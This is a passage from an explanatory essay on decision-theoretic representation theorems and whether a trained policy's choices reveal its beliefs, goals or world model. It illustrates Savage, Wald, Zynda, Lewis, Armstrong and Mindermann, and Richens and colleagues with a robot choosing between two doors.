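The construction works only if the courier's preferences meet strict conditions. There must be an outcome exactly halfway in value between any two others, and the degree of belief must come out the same whichever prizes the observer uses to measure it. Ramsey did not work out the details, and compared doing so to calculating a result to seven decimal places when it was valid only to two. Elliott (2024), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, gives a modern version of the theorem and shows that when some of these conditions fail, the measured degree of belief usually becomes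 less precise rather than meaningless. For example, if the courier ranks the prospect between outcomes worth 0.75 and 1, and no other outcome falls between those two, the degree of belief lies between 0.75 and 1.

Even when all its conditions hold, Elliott's version guarantees only that the degrees of belief in P and in not-P add up to 1. It measures each proposition separately, so it doesn't ensure that degrees of belief in different propositions are consistent with each other. According to Bradley, proving that degrees of belief obey all the laws of probability requires the further assumption that any proposition can become exactly as desirable as any other if the right circumstances accompany it.

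### Savage's states, outcomes and acts

Leonard Savage's 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics* contains the best-known theorem of this kind. *Savage for dummies and experts* (Abdellaoui and Wakker, 2020) sets out its framework. A *state* is a full description of whatever the agent is uncertain about, and exactly one state is true. An *outcome* is anything the agent may end up with. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state.

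At the fork there are four states, because each of the two doors will either open or stay shut. The three outcomes are getting the left parcel, getting the right parcel and getting nothing. An act assigns one of these outcomes to each state, so there are 3⁴ = 81 acts. Going left, for example, gives the left parcel in the two states where the left door opens and nothing in the other two. The robot can perform only two of the 81 acts. The other 79 include strange ones, such as receiving the right parcel only if both doors stay shut.

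Savage assumed that the agent has preferences among all the acts, and that these obey six axioms:

1. The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive: if f is at least as good as g, and g at least as good as h, then f is at least as good as h.
2. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what that shared outcome is.
3. Replacing one outcome with a better one makes an act better, unless the agent treats the states concerned as impossible.
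4. If the agent would rather bet on event A than on event B for one prize, it would rather bet on A for any prize.
5. The agent prefers some outcome to some other outcome.
6. If the agent prefers f to g, someone could divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing what either act yields in that event alone would not reverse the preference.

The fourth axiom lets the observer tell which of two events the agent considers more likely without knowing how much the prizes are worth. The sixth ensures that events can be divided finely enough to measure probabilities. Suppose the agent considers 100 numbered tickets equally likely to win a draw. If it would rather bet on the left door opening than on one of tickets 1 to 62 winning, but would rather bet on one of tickets 1 to 63 winning than on the door, its probability that the left door opens is between 0.62 and 0.63.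 This is the matching method, except that the observer infers from the agent's preferences that it considers the tickets equally likely.

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all six axioms, there is a probability P for events and a utility u for outcomes such that the agent prefers whichever act has the higher expected utility. With finitely many states, the expected utility of an act f is the sum of P(s) × u(f(s)) over all states s. The utility is unique except for its zero point and unit. A seventh axiom deals with acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

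*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* describes the probability as unique only "given u". Savage's formula gives each outcome the same utility in every state, and under that restriction only one probability fits the preferences. If an outcome's utility may vary from state to state, as the umbrella's does, other probabilities also fit the same preferences.

The sixth axiom also requires infinitely many states, so the four at the fork are not enough. An observer could get infinitely many by combining these four with, for example, the exact position where a spinning pointer stops. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove a version of the theorem with weaker conditions that covers some finite cases, including any finite number of equally likely states.

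### Beliefs about what an action will cause

Savage's theorem takes the outcomes of each act as given, so it doesn't describe how an agent thinks its actions cause those outcomes. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) derive these causal beliefs as well. They describe the world with variables and equations for how some variables determine others. Factors outside the model determine the *exogenous* variables, such as whether anyone is in the room behind the left door, and the equations determine the *endogenous* ones, such as whether the door is open. An action sets one or more endogenous variables to chosen values, and it can be conditional, as in "if someone is in, ring the bell".

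Causal beliefs are inferred from indifference between options. Suppose a courier is at a shut door, someone is in, and nobody has rung the bell. If the courier is indifferent between just ringing the bell and ringing it while also having the door opened by other means, then the courier treats ringing as enough to open the door.

Halpern and Piermont's five axioms require, roughly, that:

- the agent ranks conditional actions consistently, in a way that allows an expected-utility description;
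- it may be uncertain about the exogenous variables but not about the equations;
- after any action, every other variable has some value;
- setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing;
- causes do not run in circles.

An agent's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some causal model, probability and utility represent them. The causal model is unique only if the indifference test always picks out a single value. For example, a courier who doesn't care whether the door is open would also be indifferent to somebody holding it shut. A model in which the bell opens the door and one in which it does nothing would then fit the courier's preferences equally well.

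This is closer to a belief about the future than anything in Savage's theorem, since it concerns what would follow if the agent acted. But it covers only single-step decisions, so it doesn't apply to a courier who plans to ring one bell, see what happens and then try another door.

### Wald's theorem and undominated rules

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem starts from a *decision rule*, which is in effect a reactive policy whose input is an observation. The statistician knows, for each possible state of the world, how likely each observation is and how large a loss each action brings. One rule *dominates* another if its expected loss is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule dominates it.

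Suppose there are two sorts of day. On left days only the left door opens, on right days only the right door does, and the parcels are identical. The robot can see whether light shows under the left door, which happens on 90% of left days and, because people forget to switch off the lamp, on 20% of right days. The loss is 1 if the robot misses the parcel, so the expected loss is the chance of missing it:

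| Rule | Loss on left days | Loss on right days |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 0 | 1 |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 |
| Go left if there is light, otherwise right | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Go right if there is light, otherwise left | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Following the light dominates doing the opposite. No rule, or random mix of rules, dominates any of the other three.

A *prior* assigns each state a probability before any observation, and a rule is *Bayes* for a prior if it has the lowest average loss under that prior. *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* (Duanmu and Roy, 2016) explains that when there are finitely many states and losses are finite, every admissible rule is Bayes for some prior. Conversely, a rule is always admissible if it is Bayes for a prior that gives every state a positive probability.

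With infinitely many states, an admissible rule may not be Bayes for any prior. Under some further conditions it is still a limit of Bayes rules, but Charles Stein showed that a limit of Bayes rules can also be inadmissible. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the connection in another way, by letting priors give some states infinitely small weights.

*On Experiments* (2025) describes picking an admissible rule as equivalent to picking a prior. The fork example shows that this is too strong if it means each rule goes with just one prior. If q is the prior probability of a left day, the average loss is 0.1q + 0.2(1 − q) for following the light, 1 − q for always going left, and q for always going right. Following the light is therefore best for every q from 2/11 to 8/9, or about 0.18 to 0.89. An observer can infer only that the robot acts as if a left day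 were at least as likely as a right day when there is light, and no more likely when there isn't.

The theorem does not require preferences over imaginary acts, but the observer must supply the losses and the probability of each observation, and know that the rule is admissible. Large trained networks are probably not admissible, because correcting a plain mistake would reduce the expected loss in some states without increasing it in any.

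### What a policy supplies

The theorems of Ramsey, Savage, and Halpern and Piermont start from a ranking, which a policy doesn't provide. As Richens and colleagues point out, Savage's theorem needs an order of preference over all actions, whereas a policy specifies only the most preferred. When a robot goes left at the fork, it provides information about only one of the 3,240 pairs among the 81 available acts, and it may have been indifferent between the two acts in that pair. In Halpern and Piermont's framework, "if there is light, go left; otherwise go right" is a single conditional action, so a robot's entire reactive policy may be one entry in the ranking that their theorem requires.

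Some policies reveal more than their first choice. The searchless chess network of Ruoss and colleagues scores every legal move, so an observer can also see its second and third choices. But it has no score for an imaginary act such as "win if the opponent castles within five moves, and lose otherwise". With a goal-conditioned policy, an observer can use well-chosen pairs of competing goals as bets. The observer still has to assume that the policy pursues the goals it receives, and Richens and colleagues note that most current AI systems don't satisfy Savage's rationality axioms.

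### Beliefs for a random policy

Richens and colleagues use a policy that picks every action with equal probability to show that beliefs fitted to behaviour can mean little. At the fork, such a robot goes left or right at random. If the left parcel is worth 5 and the right parcel 6, this is rational for a robot that believes the left door opens with probability 0.6 and the right with probability 0.5, because both branches then have an expected value of 3. It is also rational with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.25. If the robot places no value on parcels, any probabilities fit its choices, although Savage's fifth axiom excludes an agent with no preferences among outcomes.

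Someone could write this policy without knowing anything about the doors, and the robot needs no training. The observer gets the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 by searching for numbers that would make the robot's behaviour rational.

Stricter assumptions can rule such descriptions out. In the example of left days and right days, a robot that ignores the light and chooses at random misses the parcel half the time on both kinds of day. Following the light dominates choosing at random, and no prior makes the random choice optimal. Here the observer has fixed the losses and how the light relates to the doors, which leaves less freedom to invent beliefs that fit the robot's choices.

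Random behaviour isn't evidence that beliefs are absent. Elliott discusses an imaginary Zen monk, devised by Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, who is indifferent between all outcomes. The monk might choose at random and reveal no degrees of belief, but could still have them.

### What a theorem can establish about a trained policy

A representation theorem can show that no beliefs of a certain kind fit a policy. Suppose a robot at a junction with three branches prefers left to right, right to middle and middle to left, and keeps these preferences after small changes in the parcels' values that would break a tie. If closing a branch tells the robot nothing about the doors, no fixed set of probabilities and utilities can make those choices rational. Halpern and Piermont present their result as a way to test whether a decision maker's preferences are consistent with any causal model.

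Passing a test like this can be easy. A robot that goes left however much the parcels are worth, provided neither value is negative, acts as if it were certain that the right door will never open. Since as-if beliefs need not match the real chances, the robot would pass even if the right door opened every day. Passing also would not show that the robot had learned anything from its surroundings, because the theorems concern only whether an agent's choices are consistent with one another.

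A common objection is that these theorems show only that an agent behaves *as if* it had certain beliefs. Elliott agrees but replies that the same is true of theorems about measuring physical quantities. Such a theorem can show that momentum behaves as if mass and velocity determined it, and physicists still use the relationship to measure things because they have other reasons to accept it. On Elliott's reading, Ramsey presupposed that people act on their beliefs and desires, and used the theorem to explain how such beliefs could have numerical strengths. Ramsey's 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced that psychological reading with one that treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility.

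For a trained policy, the measurement reading requires evidence that something inside the policy functions as a belief. The robot that stores probabilities of 0.8 for the left door and 0.5 for the right provides this evidence, because it uses both numbers to choose, and their ratio is the 1.6 that an observer infers from its switching point. A robot with the rule "go left unless the right parcel is worth more than 1.6 times the left one" would switch at the same point without storing a probability for either door.

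## Why can the same choices fit different beliefs?

A robot that values the two parcels equally can rationally go left at the fork if it gives the left door a 0.8 chance of opening and the right door 0.5. A robot that values the left parcel twice as much as the right can also rationally go left if it gives the left door a 0.4 chance and the right door 0.5. If the right parcel is worth 1, going left has an expected value of 0.8 for both robots (0.8 × 1 and 0.4 × 2), and going right has an expected value of 0.5. So an observer who sees a robot go left can't tell which door it considers more likely to open.

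Putting a copy of the left parcel behind both doors would distinguish these two robots. The one with 0.8 and 0.5 would still go left, but the one with 0.4 and 0.5 would now go right, because it would be choosing between 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. This test works only if the parcel is worth the same to the robot whichever doors are open.

### Values that depend on the state

Suppose the parcels contain lunch for the staff, and the left door opens only when the staff are in. A parcel is then worth more when the left door opens. Utility is *state-dependent* when the worth of an outcome depends on the state. If U(x, s) is the utility of outcome x in state s, the expected utility of an act f is the sum of P(s) × U(f(s), s) over all states s.

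Each term in this sum is a product, so an observer can divide P(s) by any positive number k(s) and multiply the utilities in that state by the same number without changing the term. The new numbers P(s)/k(s) may not add up to 1. To turn them into probabilities, the observer divides each by their total, Z:

Z = sum of P(s)/k(s) over all states

Q(s) = P(s) / (k(s) × Z)

V(x, s) = k(s) × U(x, s)

Under Q and V, each act's expected utility is its old expected utility divided by Z. Since Z is the same positive number for every act, the agent's ranking of acts doesn't change. The observer can fit this ranking with any Q that gives positive probability to the same states as P, by setting k(s) = P(s)/Q(s).

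At the fork, suppose the doors open independently with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and that either parcel is worth 1 in every state. The last two columns of this table fit the same preferences:

| State | P | Worth of a parcel | Q | Worth of a parcel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both doors open | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Only the left opens | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Only the right opens | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1/3 |
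| Neither opens | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1/3 |

Under Q, the left door opens with probability 0.4 and the right with probability 0.5. Going left is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and going right is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.5. These values are the same as under P, and so are the expected utilities of all 81 acts that Savage's framework allows at the fork. Putting identical parcels behind the doors therefore no longer distinguishes P from Q, and neither does any other bet with parcels as prizes.

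Savage's axioms exclude only some kinds of state-dependent utility. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in rain, and sunglasses to an umbrella in dry weather, violates the third axiom, because swapping one for the other improves an act in some states and worsens it in others. But k(s) rescales all the utilities in a state together, so the outcomes keep their order within each state and the agent's ranking of acts still satisfies every axiom. Savage's probability is unique because he assumed that each outcome has the same utility in every state, and an observer can't check that assumption against the agent's preferences.

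"When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief", a 1990 paper by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, addresses this problem, which can arise when bets pay out in different currencies. Suppose a courier considers left days and right days equally likely, and the canteen charges half price on left days. A canteen voucher then buys two meals on a left day and one on a right day. To the courier, a bet that pays a voucher on left days is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 meal, and one that pays on right days is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 meals. An experimenter who assumes vouchers have a fixed value will infer that the courier's probability for a left day is 2/3. An experimenter who uses cash will infer 1/2, provided cash is worth the same to the courier on both days. The quadratic scoring rule also gives 2/3 if the courier pays the penalty in vouchers, because that is the probability q that minimises the expected penalty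 in meals, 0.5 × 2 × (1 − q)² + 0.5 × q².

Cash seems the better choice here only because we have assumed its value doesn't change from day to day. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that preferences with event-dependent utilities fit more than one probability, but they offer an economic reason for choosing one as the agent's subjective probability.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory has a related ambiguity. In this theory, the agent ranks propositions by how welcome it would be to learn that they are true. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* gives a formula, which it credits to Ethan Bolker and Kurt Gödel, for changing an agent's probabilities C and values V without changing the ranking:

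C′(X) = C(X) × (1 + kV(X))

V′(X) = V(X) × (1 + k) / (1 + kV(X))

Suppose the agent gives the left door a 0.8 chance of opening. On a scale where learning nothing new has a value of 0, suppose also that learning the door will open has a value of 0.25 and learning it will stay shut has a value of −1. With k = 0.5, the probability that the door opens becomes 0.9, and the two values become 1/3 and −3. Applying the same formula to every other proposition leaves the agent's whole ranking unchanged. In effect, the ranking fixes the product of probability and value for each proposition, up to a choice of scale, but not the probability and value separately.

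### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

So far, the rival descriptions have all used probabilities. Zynda (2000) pointed out in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, if the observer changes the rule for combining belief and utility. Elliott works through Zynda's example in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Each probability p becomes 9p + 1, so a certainty gets 10 and an impossibility gets 1.

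For the robot with chances of 0.8 and 0.5 and parcels worth 5 and 6, the expected values are 4 for left and 3 for right, ignoring discounting. Its new degrees of belief that the left and right doors will open are 8.2 and 5.5. These are not probabilities on any scale, because its degrees of belief that the left door will open and that it will stay shut are 8.2 and 2.8, which add up to 11, while its degree of belief in a certainty is only 10. The new rule multiplies each utility by the degree of belief and then subtracts the utility, so left scores 8.2 × 5 − 5 = 36 and right scores 5.5 × 6 − 6 = 27. The rule gives every act nine times its original expected value, so the robot makes the same choices.

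Zynda concluded that someone doesn't necessarily have subjective probabilities just because we can represent them that way. He saw two main ways to keep using representation theorems to argue that rational degrees of belief are probabilities. The first is to treat talk of degrees of belief as not literally describing a mental state, or as describing only an order, such as being more confident that the left door will open than the right. The second is to use other considerations, such as simplicity, to argue that the description with probabilities is the only true one.

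Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that there is more to belief than ranking possibilities by how likely they are. If only the order is real, it makes no sense to say that a person thinks the left door is *much* more likely to open, or that one person is more confident than another. Yet such differences seem to affect behaviour. We hardly need to think before choosing between a bet on 2 + 2 = 4 and a bet on a former president being an alien, but we take longer over two bets that seem about equally likely to win.

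Elliott offers a way to keep these differences without insisting on one set of numbers. We usually measure length so that the length of a whole is the sum of the lengths of its parts. If we replaced each length m with 10^m, it would be the product instead. Physicists would have to rewrite their laws, but the laws would describe the same world. We can convert degrees of belief in the same way. If 0.8 becomes 10^0.8, or about 6.31, and 0.5 becomes 10^0.5, or about 3.16, the matching rule for scoring an option raises the new degree of belief to the power of the utility. Left then scores 10^4 = 10,000 and right scores 10^3 = 1,000, so the robot still goes left.

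Elliott counts two theories as equivalent if one can be translated into the other using one fixed rule for every degree of belief and another for every utility. The translation must also preserve the agent's preferences and still allow any beliefs to be combined with any utilities. Zynda's numbers meet these conditions. The rescaled probabilities in the table do not, because a parcel worth 1 becomes worth 2 in some states and 1/3 in others, and no fixed rule can convert 1 into both. A robot that gives the left door a 0.4 chance of opening therefore has a different belief from one that gives it 0.8, even though they make the same choices.

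Attitudes to risk allow another real rival explanation of the robot's choices. An observer could square the robot's probabilities, giving 0.64 and 0.25, and add that the robot exaggerates every chance by taking its square root before choosing. The choices would again be the same. Elliott says that, on the usual reading of such theories, this describes a different psychology, in which the robot has less confidence in both doors and a separate taste for risk.

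Finding 8.2 stored in one robot's network and 0.8 in another's would not show that the robots have different beliefs, because they might combine those numbers with the parcels' values in different ways.

Some theorists think that even when utility is state-dependent, there is no fact about which description of an agent's beliefs is the right one. Konek's *Comparative Probabilities* describes the view of Savage and Bruno de Finetti that being more confident of X than of Y is, roughly, preferring a dollar bet on X to a dollar bet on Y. If belief is only a pattern in preferences, then descriptions that fit the same preferences do not disagree. The ambiguity is then harmless, but "the robot thinks the left door will probably open" and "the robot thinks it will probably stay shut" can both describe the same robot.

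### Holmes and Moriarty

Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems cannot explain what degrees of belief are. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him all the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do so, yet he prefers and chooses a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem uses only his preferences, so it still assigns him his old beliefs.

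The claim that no mind could be in such a state assumes that beliefs and desires necessarily guide preferences. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption doesn't follow from the theorem, and they ask whether it is meant as an empirical claim or as a definition.

Much evidence contradicts the claim that Savage's theorem describes real people. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 rather than $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 rather than $2,295 for a computer, although the saving is the same. Experiments have also found that people systematically break Savage's axioms, including the requirement that preferences be transitive. The theorem might still describe people approximately, but Meacham and Weisberg think that other theories of choice do this better. They also object to the claim that the theorem would describe our beliefs if we did obey the axioms, because nobody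 has evidence about the minds of people so unlike us.

If the link is a definition, anyone who breaks the axioms has no degrees of belief. Those who obey them maximise expected utility by definition, so there is no point in advising them to do it.

Much of this evidence is about people and doesn't carry over to robots. A well-trained policy may obey the axioms at the fork better than a person would. But a policy, like a person, can fit a description without having the beliefs it mentions. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we could represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller. They suggest treating degrees of belief as theoretical quantities and investigating them empirically, as psychologists do. That may be easier with a trained network, since researchers can measure and change its internal states directly.

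### Beliefs that no action depends on

David Lewis argued that even a complete list of the choices an agent would make is compatible with very different beliefs. *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* reconstructs the argument using Jeffrey's theory, which assigns values to whole possible worlds. Worlds where the agent does exactly the same things form a group. In each group, undiscovered emeralds are green in some worlds and blue in others. An interpreter can move all of each group's probability to one of its worlds with blue emeralds, and give that world the group's average value. Every action then has the same expected value as before, but the agent is now interpreted as certain that undiscovered emeralds are blue.

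The same reinterpretation works for the doors. "The robot goes left" is true both in worlds where the left door opens and in worlds where it stays shut. An interpreter can put all the probability on the worlds where it stays shut, and so describe a robot that goes left every day as certain that it will never get the parcel but valuing the trip itself.

In Savage's framework, the agent also ranks bets on the emeralds, such as "a prize if they are green, nothing if not". An observer who knows that ranking has less freedom in choosing which probabilities to attribute to the agent. But as *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content* notes, it is doubtful that there is a possible act for every such bet. For example, a robot that can only go left or right has no way to bet on emeralds.

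Lewis did not conclude that people's beliefs are indeterminate. His principle of charity also requires beliefs to be reasonable given the agent's evidence, and to change sensibly as more evidence arrives. If the robot trained on thousands of trips in which the left door opened four times in five, it is hard to justify saying that the robot is certain the door will stay shut. If the robot has a camera, we should also interpret it as believing that the left door is more likely to open when light shows under it. The requirement that beliefs change sensibly rules out less for a reactive policy, because the policy has no memory. And if training went badly, attributing reasonable beliefs to the policy may misdescribe what it learned.

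### Mistakes and goals

The earlier descriptions mostly assumed that the agent chooses well given its own beliefs and goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function R, which gives its goals, and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The observed policy is then π = p(R). The planner includes all the agent's biases and errors. The observer knows the full policy and the true transition probabilities, and wants to work out R.

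Their first theorem is that every reward function fits every policy. Whatever R is, there is some planner that turns it into π, such as one that produces π regardless of the reward. The usual way out is *Occam's razor*, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and show that this does not help. They give three descriptions that would fit any policy. Applied to the robot at the fork, these are:

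- The robot wants nothing and goes left whatever the reward.
- The robot does whatever brings the most immediate reward, and going left is rewarding in itself.
- The robot does whatever brings the least immediate reward, and going left is a punishment.

None of these descriptions mentions parcels or doors. They are nearly as short as any description can be, because any correct account of a planner and its goals must already contain enough information to produce the policy, and turning that policy into one of the three descriptions takes only a few more instructions. This is true even when the policy has a compact account, as with the noughts-and-crosses player that uses minimax. A program that applies minimax may be the shortest way to write out the player's table of moves, but then "it follows whatever table this program produces, and wants nothing" is almost as short as "it wants to win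 and uses minimax".

A reversed description is just as hard to rule out. The choices of a robot that wants parcels and plans well also fit a robot that hates parcels and plans as badly as possible. The two descriptions are about equally simple, because changing two signs turns one into the other.

These results depend on a programming language in which such changes are short to write, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that an odd enough language could make the sensible description the simplest. They also conjecture that a sensible description of a human is much more complex than the three above, citing evidence that people judge rationality differently across cultures and even from one occasion to the next. But even if a sensible description of a robot is very simple, its reversed version will be about as simple.

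Armstrong and Mindermann write about goals, but their result also applies to beliefs, because they count false beliefs among the causes of an agent's mistakes. The badly trained robot goes left when the true chances are 0.1 on the left and 0.9 on the right. It may be wrong about the doors, or it may have the right probabilities and choose the smaller expected value because of a programming error. To decide between these explanations, an observer has to assume something about which mistakes are likely. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*, and argue that people must already share some of them, because we often agree about what other people want and when they are being irrational.

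### Choices over time

When an agent cares about later rewards, an observer also has to work out how much it discounts them. Suppose a courier can take a parcel worth 4 now or wait a day for a chance of a better one, and is indifferent between the two. The value of waiting is the discount factor times the chance of getting the better parcel times its worth. This equals 4 in each of these cases:

| Discount factor | Chance | Worth of the better parcel |
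|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.25 |

The courier could be patient and doubtful, impatient and confident, or patient and confident but less keen on the better parcel.

Economists face this problem when they study *dynamic discrete choices*, in which people repeatedly choose among a few options and each choice affects what happens later. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) sets out a standard model. The agent sees the current state and a random change in each option's appeal that the observer can't see. The observer knows how often agents choose each option in each state, and how the state changes afterwards. The model assumes *rational expectations*, meaning the agent's beliefs about how the state changes are correct.

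Even if we assume the agent's beliefs are correct, its choices do not reveal its discount factor. For every discount factor from 0 up to but not including 1, some set of utilities reproduces the observed choices exactly. Abbring and Daljord credit this result to John Rust and to Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. The result also means that no data on choices and states could refute the model. Researchers often just pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. If the agent's beliefs may also be wrong, the observer can fit the same choices in even more ways.

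One remedy is to find something that affects later rewards but not current ones. The price at which a student expects to resell a textbook doesn't change how useful the book is this term. If that price affects whether students buy the book, their response shows something about how much they care about the future. Abbring and Daljord prove that such a restriction leaves only finitely many possible discount factors once values close to 1 are excluded. It can leave more than one, but in some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity for good, it leaves exactly one. The restriction also makes the model testable, because some patterns of choice no longer fit it. These results require the observer to know the probability distribution of the random changes in appeal.

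In *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, An, Hu and Xiao (2021) drop the assumption that agents' beliefs are correct and show that choices can still identify both preferences and beliefs within their model. This finding is consistent with the older result, which applies when the observer adds no further restrictions. They apply the method to survey data on American women's decisions about work.

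### Which assumptions remove which ambiguities

The table lists the ambiguities with an assumption or a kind of data that would remove each of them.

| What the choices leave open | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the robot favours the left door or the left parcel | The parcels' values, or identical parcels behind both doors |
| Whether a parcel's worth varies with the state | A prize whose worth to the robot is the same in every state |
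| Whether its degrees of belief are probabilities | A fixed rule for combining belief and utility; on Elliott's account, some versions differ only in notation |
| Whether it has beliefs about matters on which none of its actions depend | Bets on those matters, or Lewis's requirement that beliefs fit the evidence received |
| Whether it has unusual goals or makes mistakes | An assumption about how competent it is and which mistakes are likely |
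| How far beliefs, utilities and discounting each explain its choices over time | Known rewards and a known discount factor, or suitable restrictions on the model |

An engineer who has trained a robot can fill in more of this table than an economist studying strangers. The engineer chose the rewards and the discount factor, and so doesn't have to infer what training encouraged. The discount doesn't affect the choice at the fork, because both parcels are one step away and it reduces their values equally. If the robot pursues the rewards it was trained on, knowing them also removes state-dependent utility from the calculation. The engineer still has to show that the robot pursues those rewards, and that training made it good enough at getting them that its choices are evidence about the doors.

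## If a policy's goals are known, does its behaviour reveal a model of the world?

An engineer who knows the goal of the robot at the fork still can't work out a probability from seeing it go left. Richens and colleagues address this by giving a policy many different goals and recording how its choices change. From the policy and its goals, they work out a model of the environment. Route planning instead uses a model and a goal to work out a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to work out the goal.

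Zhu notes that people use "world model" for video generators, learned simulators and several other things. Here it means only estimated transition probabilities.

### Goals and competence

The theorem applies to a *controlled Markov process*, which consists of states, actions and transition probabilities, with no reward. The process must have finitely many states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must stay the same over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

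The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A *sequential goal* puts several of these in order, for example "eventually reach the door and ring the bell, then find the door open at the next step". Its *depth* is the number of sub-goals, here two. A *composite goal* joins sequential goals with "or", and its depth is that of the deepest one. The maintenance robot that must either repair a machine or alert an engineer has a composite goal.

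The theorem also requires the agent to be competent. For every composite goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any policy could have, where δ is the *failure rate*. If the best possible chance is 0.6, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must succeed with probability at least 0.3.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can use such a policy to calculate an estimate P̂ of any transition probability P, with an error of at most

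|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

for any n greater than 1. If P is 0.7 and the agent can handle goals of depth 101, the error is at most 0.065 when δ = 0 and 0.092 when δ = 0.5. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9 still gives an error of at most 0.065 if it keeps to that rate up to depth 1,001.

The method is less informative about rare events. If P is 0.01, then even for an optimal agent the bound at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than P. An agent can therefore be competent at goals of this depth even if its policy does not distinguish a one-in-a-hundred event from an impossible one.

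### Ten tries at a door

Suppose a robot can ring the bell at a door, and the door opens with probability 0.7 each time. The door then shuts, and the robot can come back and ring again as often as it likes. An observer who doesn't know the probability gives the robot a composite goal with two options:

- go left first, then ring ten times, with the door opening at most k times;
- go right first, then ring ten times, with the door opening more than k times.

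The robot has no influence over how often the door opens. All it can do is pick the more likely option, and its first move shows which one it has picked. The observer repeats this with different values of k:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

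An optimal robot goes right for every k up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The observer divides the switching point, 7, by the 10 tries and gets 0.7. The exact match with the door's true probability is partly luck, since the robot would switch at the same point for any probability from about 0.64 to 0.74.

The proof works because the robot can always get back to the door. Every state is reachable from every other, so some policy returns to the door sooner or later with certainty, and the goal sets no deadline. The robot's chance of success therefore depends only on its first move and on P. In N tries, the chance of exactly r openings is

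N! / (r!(N − r)!) × P^r × (1 − P)^(N − r)

This is the binomial distribution. An optimal robot switches at its median, which is always within 1 of N × P.

A less competent robot may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may pick the less likely option only if that option is at least half as likely as the other. At k = 5 it must go right, because 0.15 is less than half of 0.85, and at k = 8 it must go left. At k = 6 and k = 7 it may do either. Its first switch therefore comes at k = 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate is between 0.6 and 0.8.

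For the general case, Richens and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far from its mean. It gives a maximum error of √(P(1 − P) / (N(1 − δ))). Each try uses two sub-goals, ringing the bell and getting the right result, and the first move uses one more, so N tries make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. For example, 50 tries make a goal of depth 101. Replacing N with (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem.

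### Competing goals as bets

This procedure is a form of elicitation but, unlike the matching method, it doesn't need an urn. The chance of more than k openings in ten tries is a known function of P, so each choice shows whether P is above or below a particular value.

Competing goals also avoid the problem of prizes whose worth varies with the state. Either option achieves the same goal, so the observer doesn't need to know how much the robot values anything. Setting k = 10 also helps to check the assumption that the policy pursues the goals it receives. The door can't open more than ten times in ten tries, so a robot that pursues the goal must go left, whatever P is.

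The method needs goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about optimal *myopic* agents, which handle only goals that they must achieve immediately after their first action. It shows that such an agent's choices put no limits on any individual transition probability. For example, if both doors at the fork open with the same probability, a robot whose goal is to face an open door at the next step can optimally go left or right. Going left is optimal whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9, so an observer can't infer the probability from the choice.

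The robot's choice still shows that the left door is at least as likely to open as the right one. The earlier limit of five in six for the right door came from the parcels' unequal values. A one-step goal is either achieved or not, so it does not provide a scale for setting such a limit. With repeated tries, the observer can create a scale by changing k.

### An experiment with imperfect agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes in any given state. They trained ten agents for each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration.

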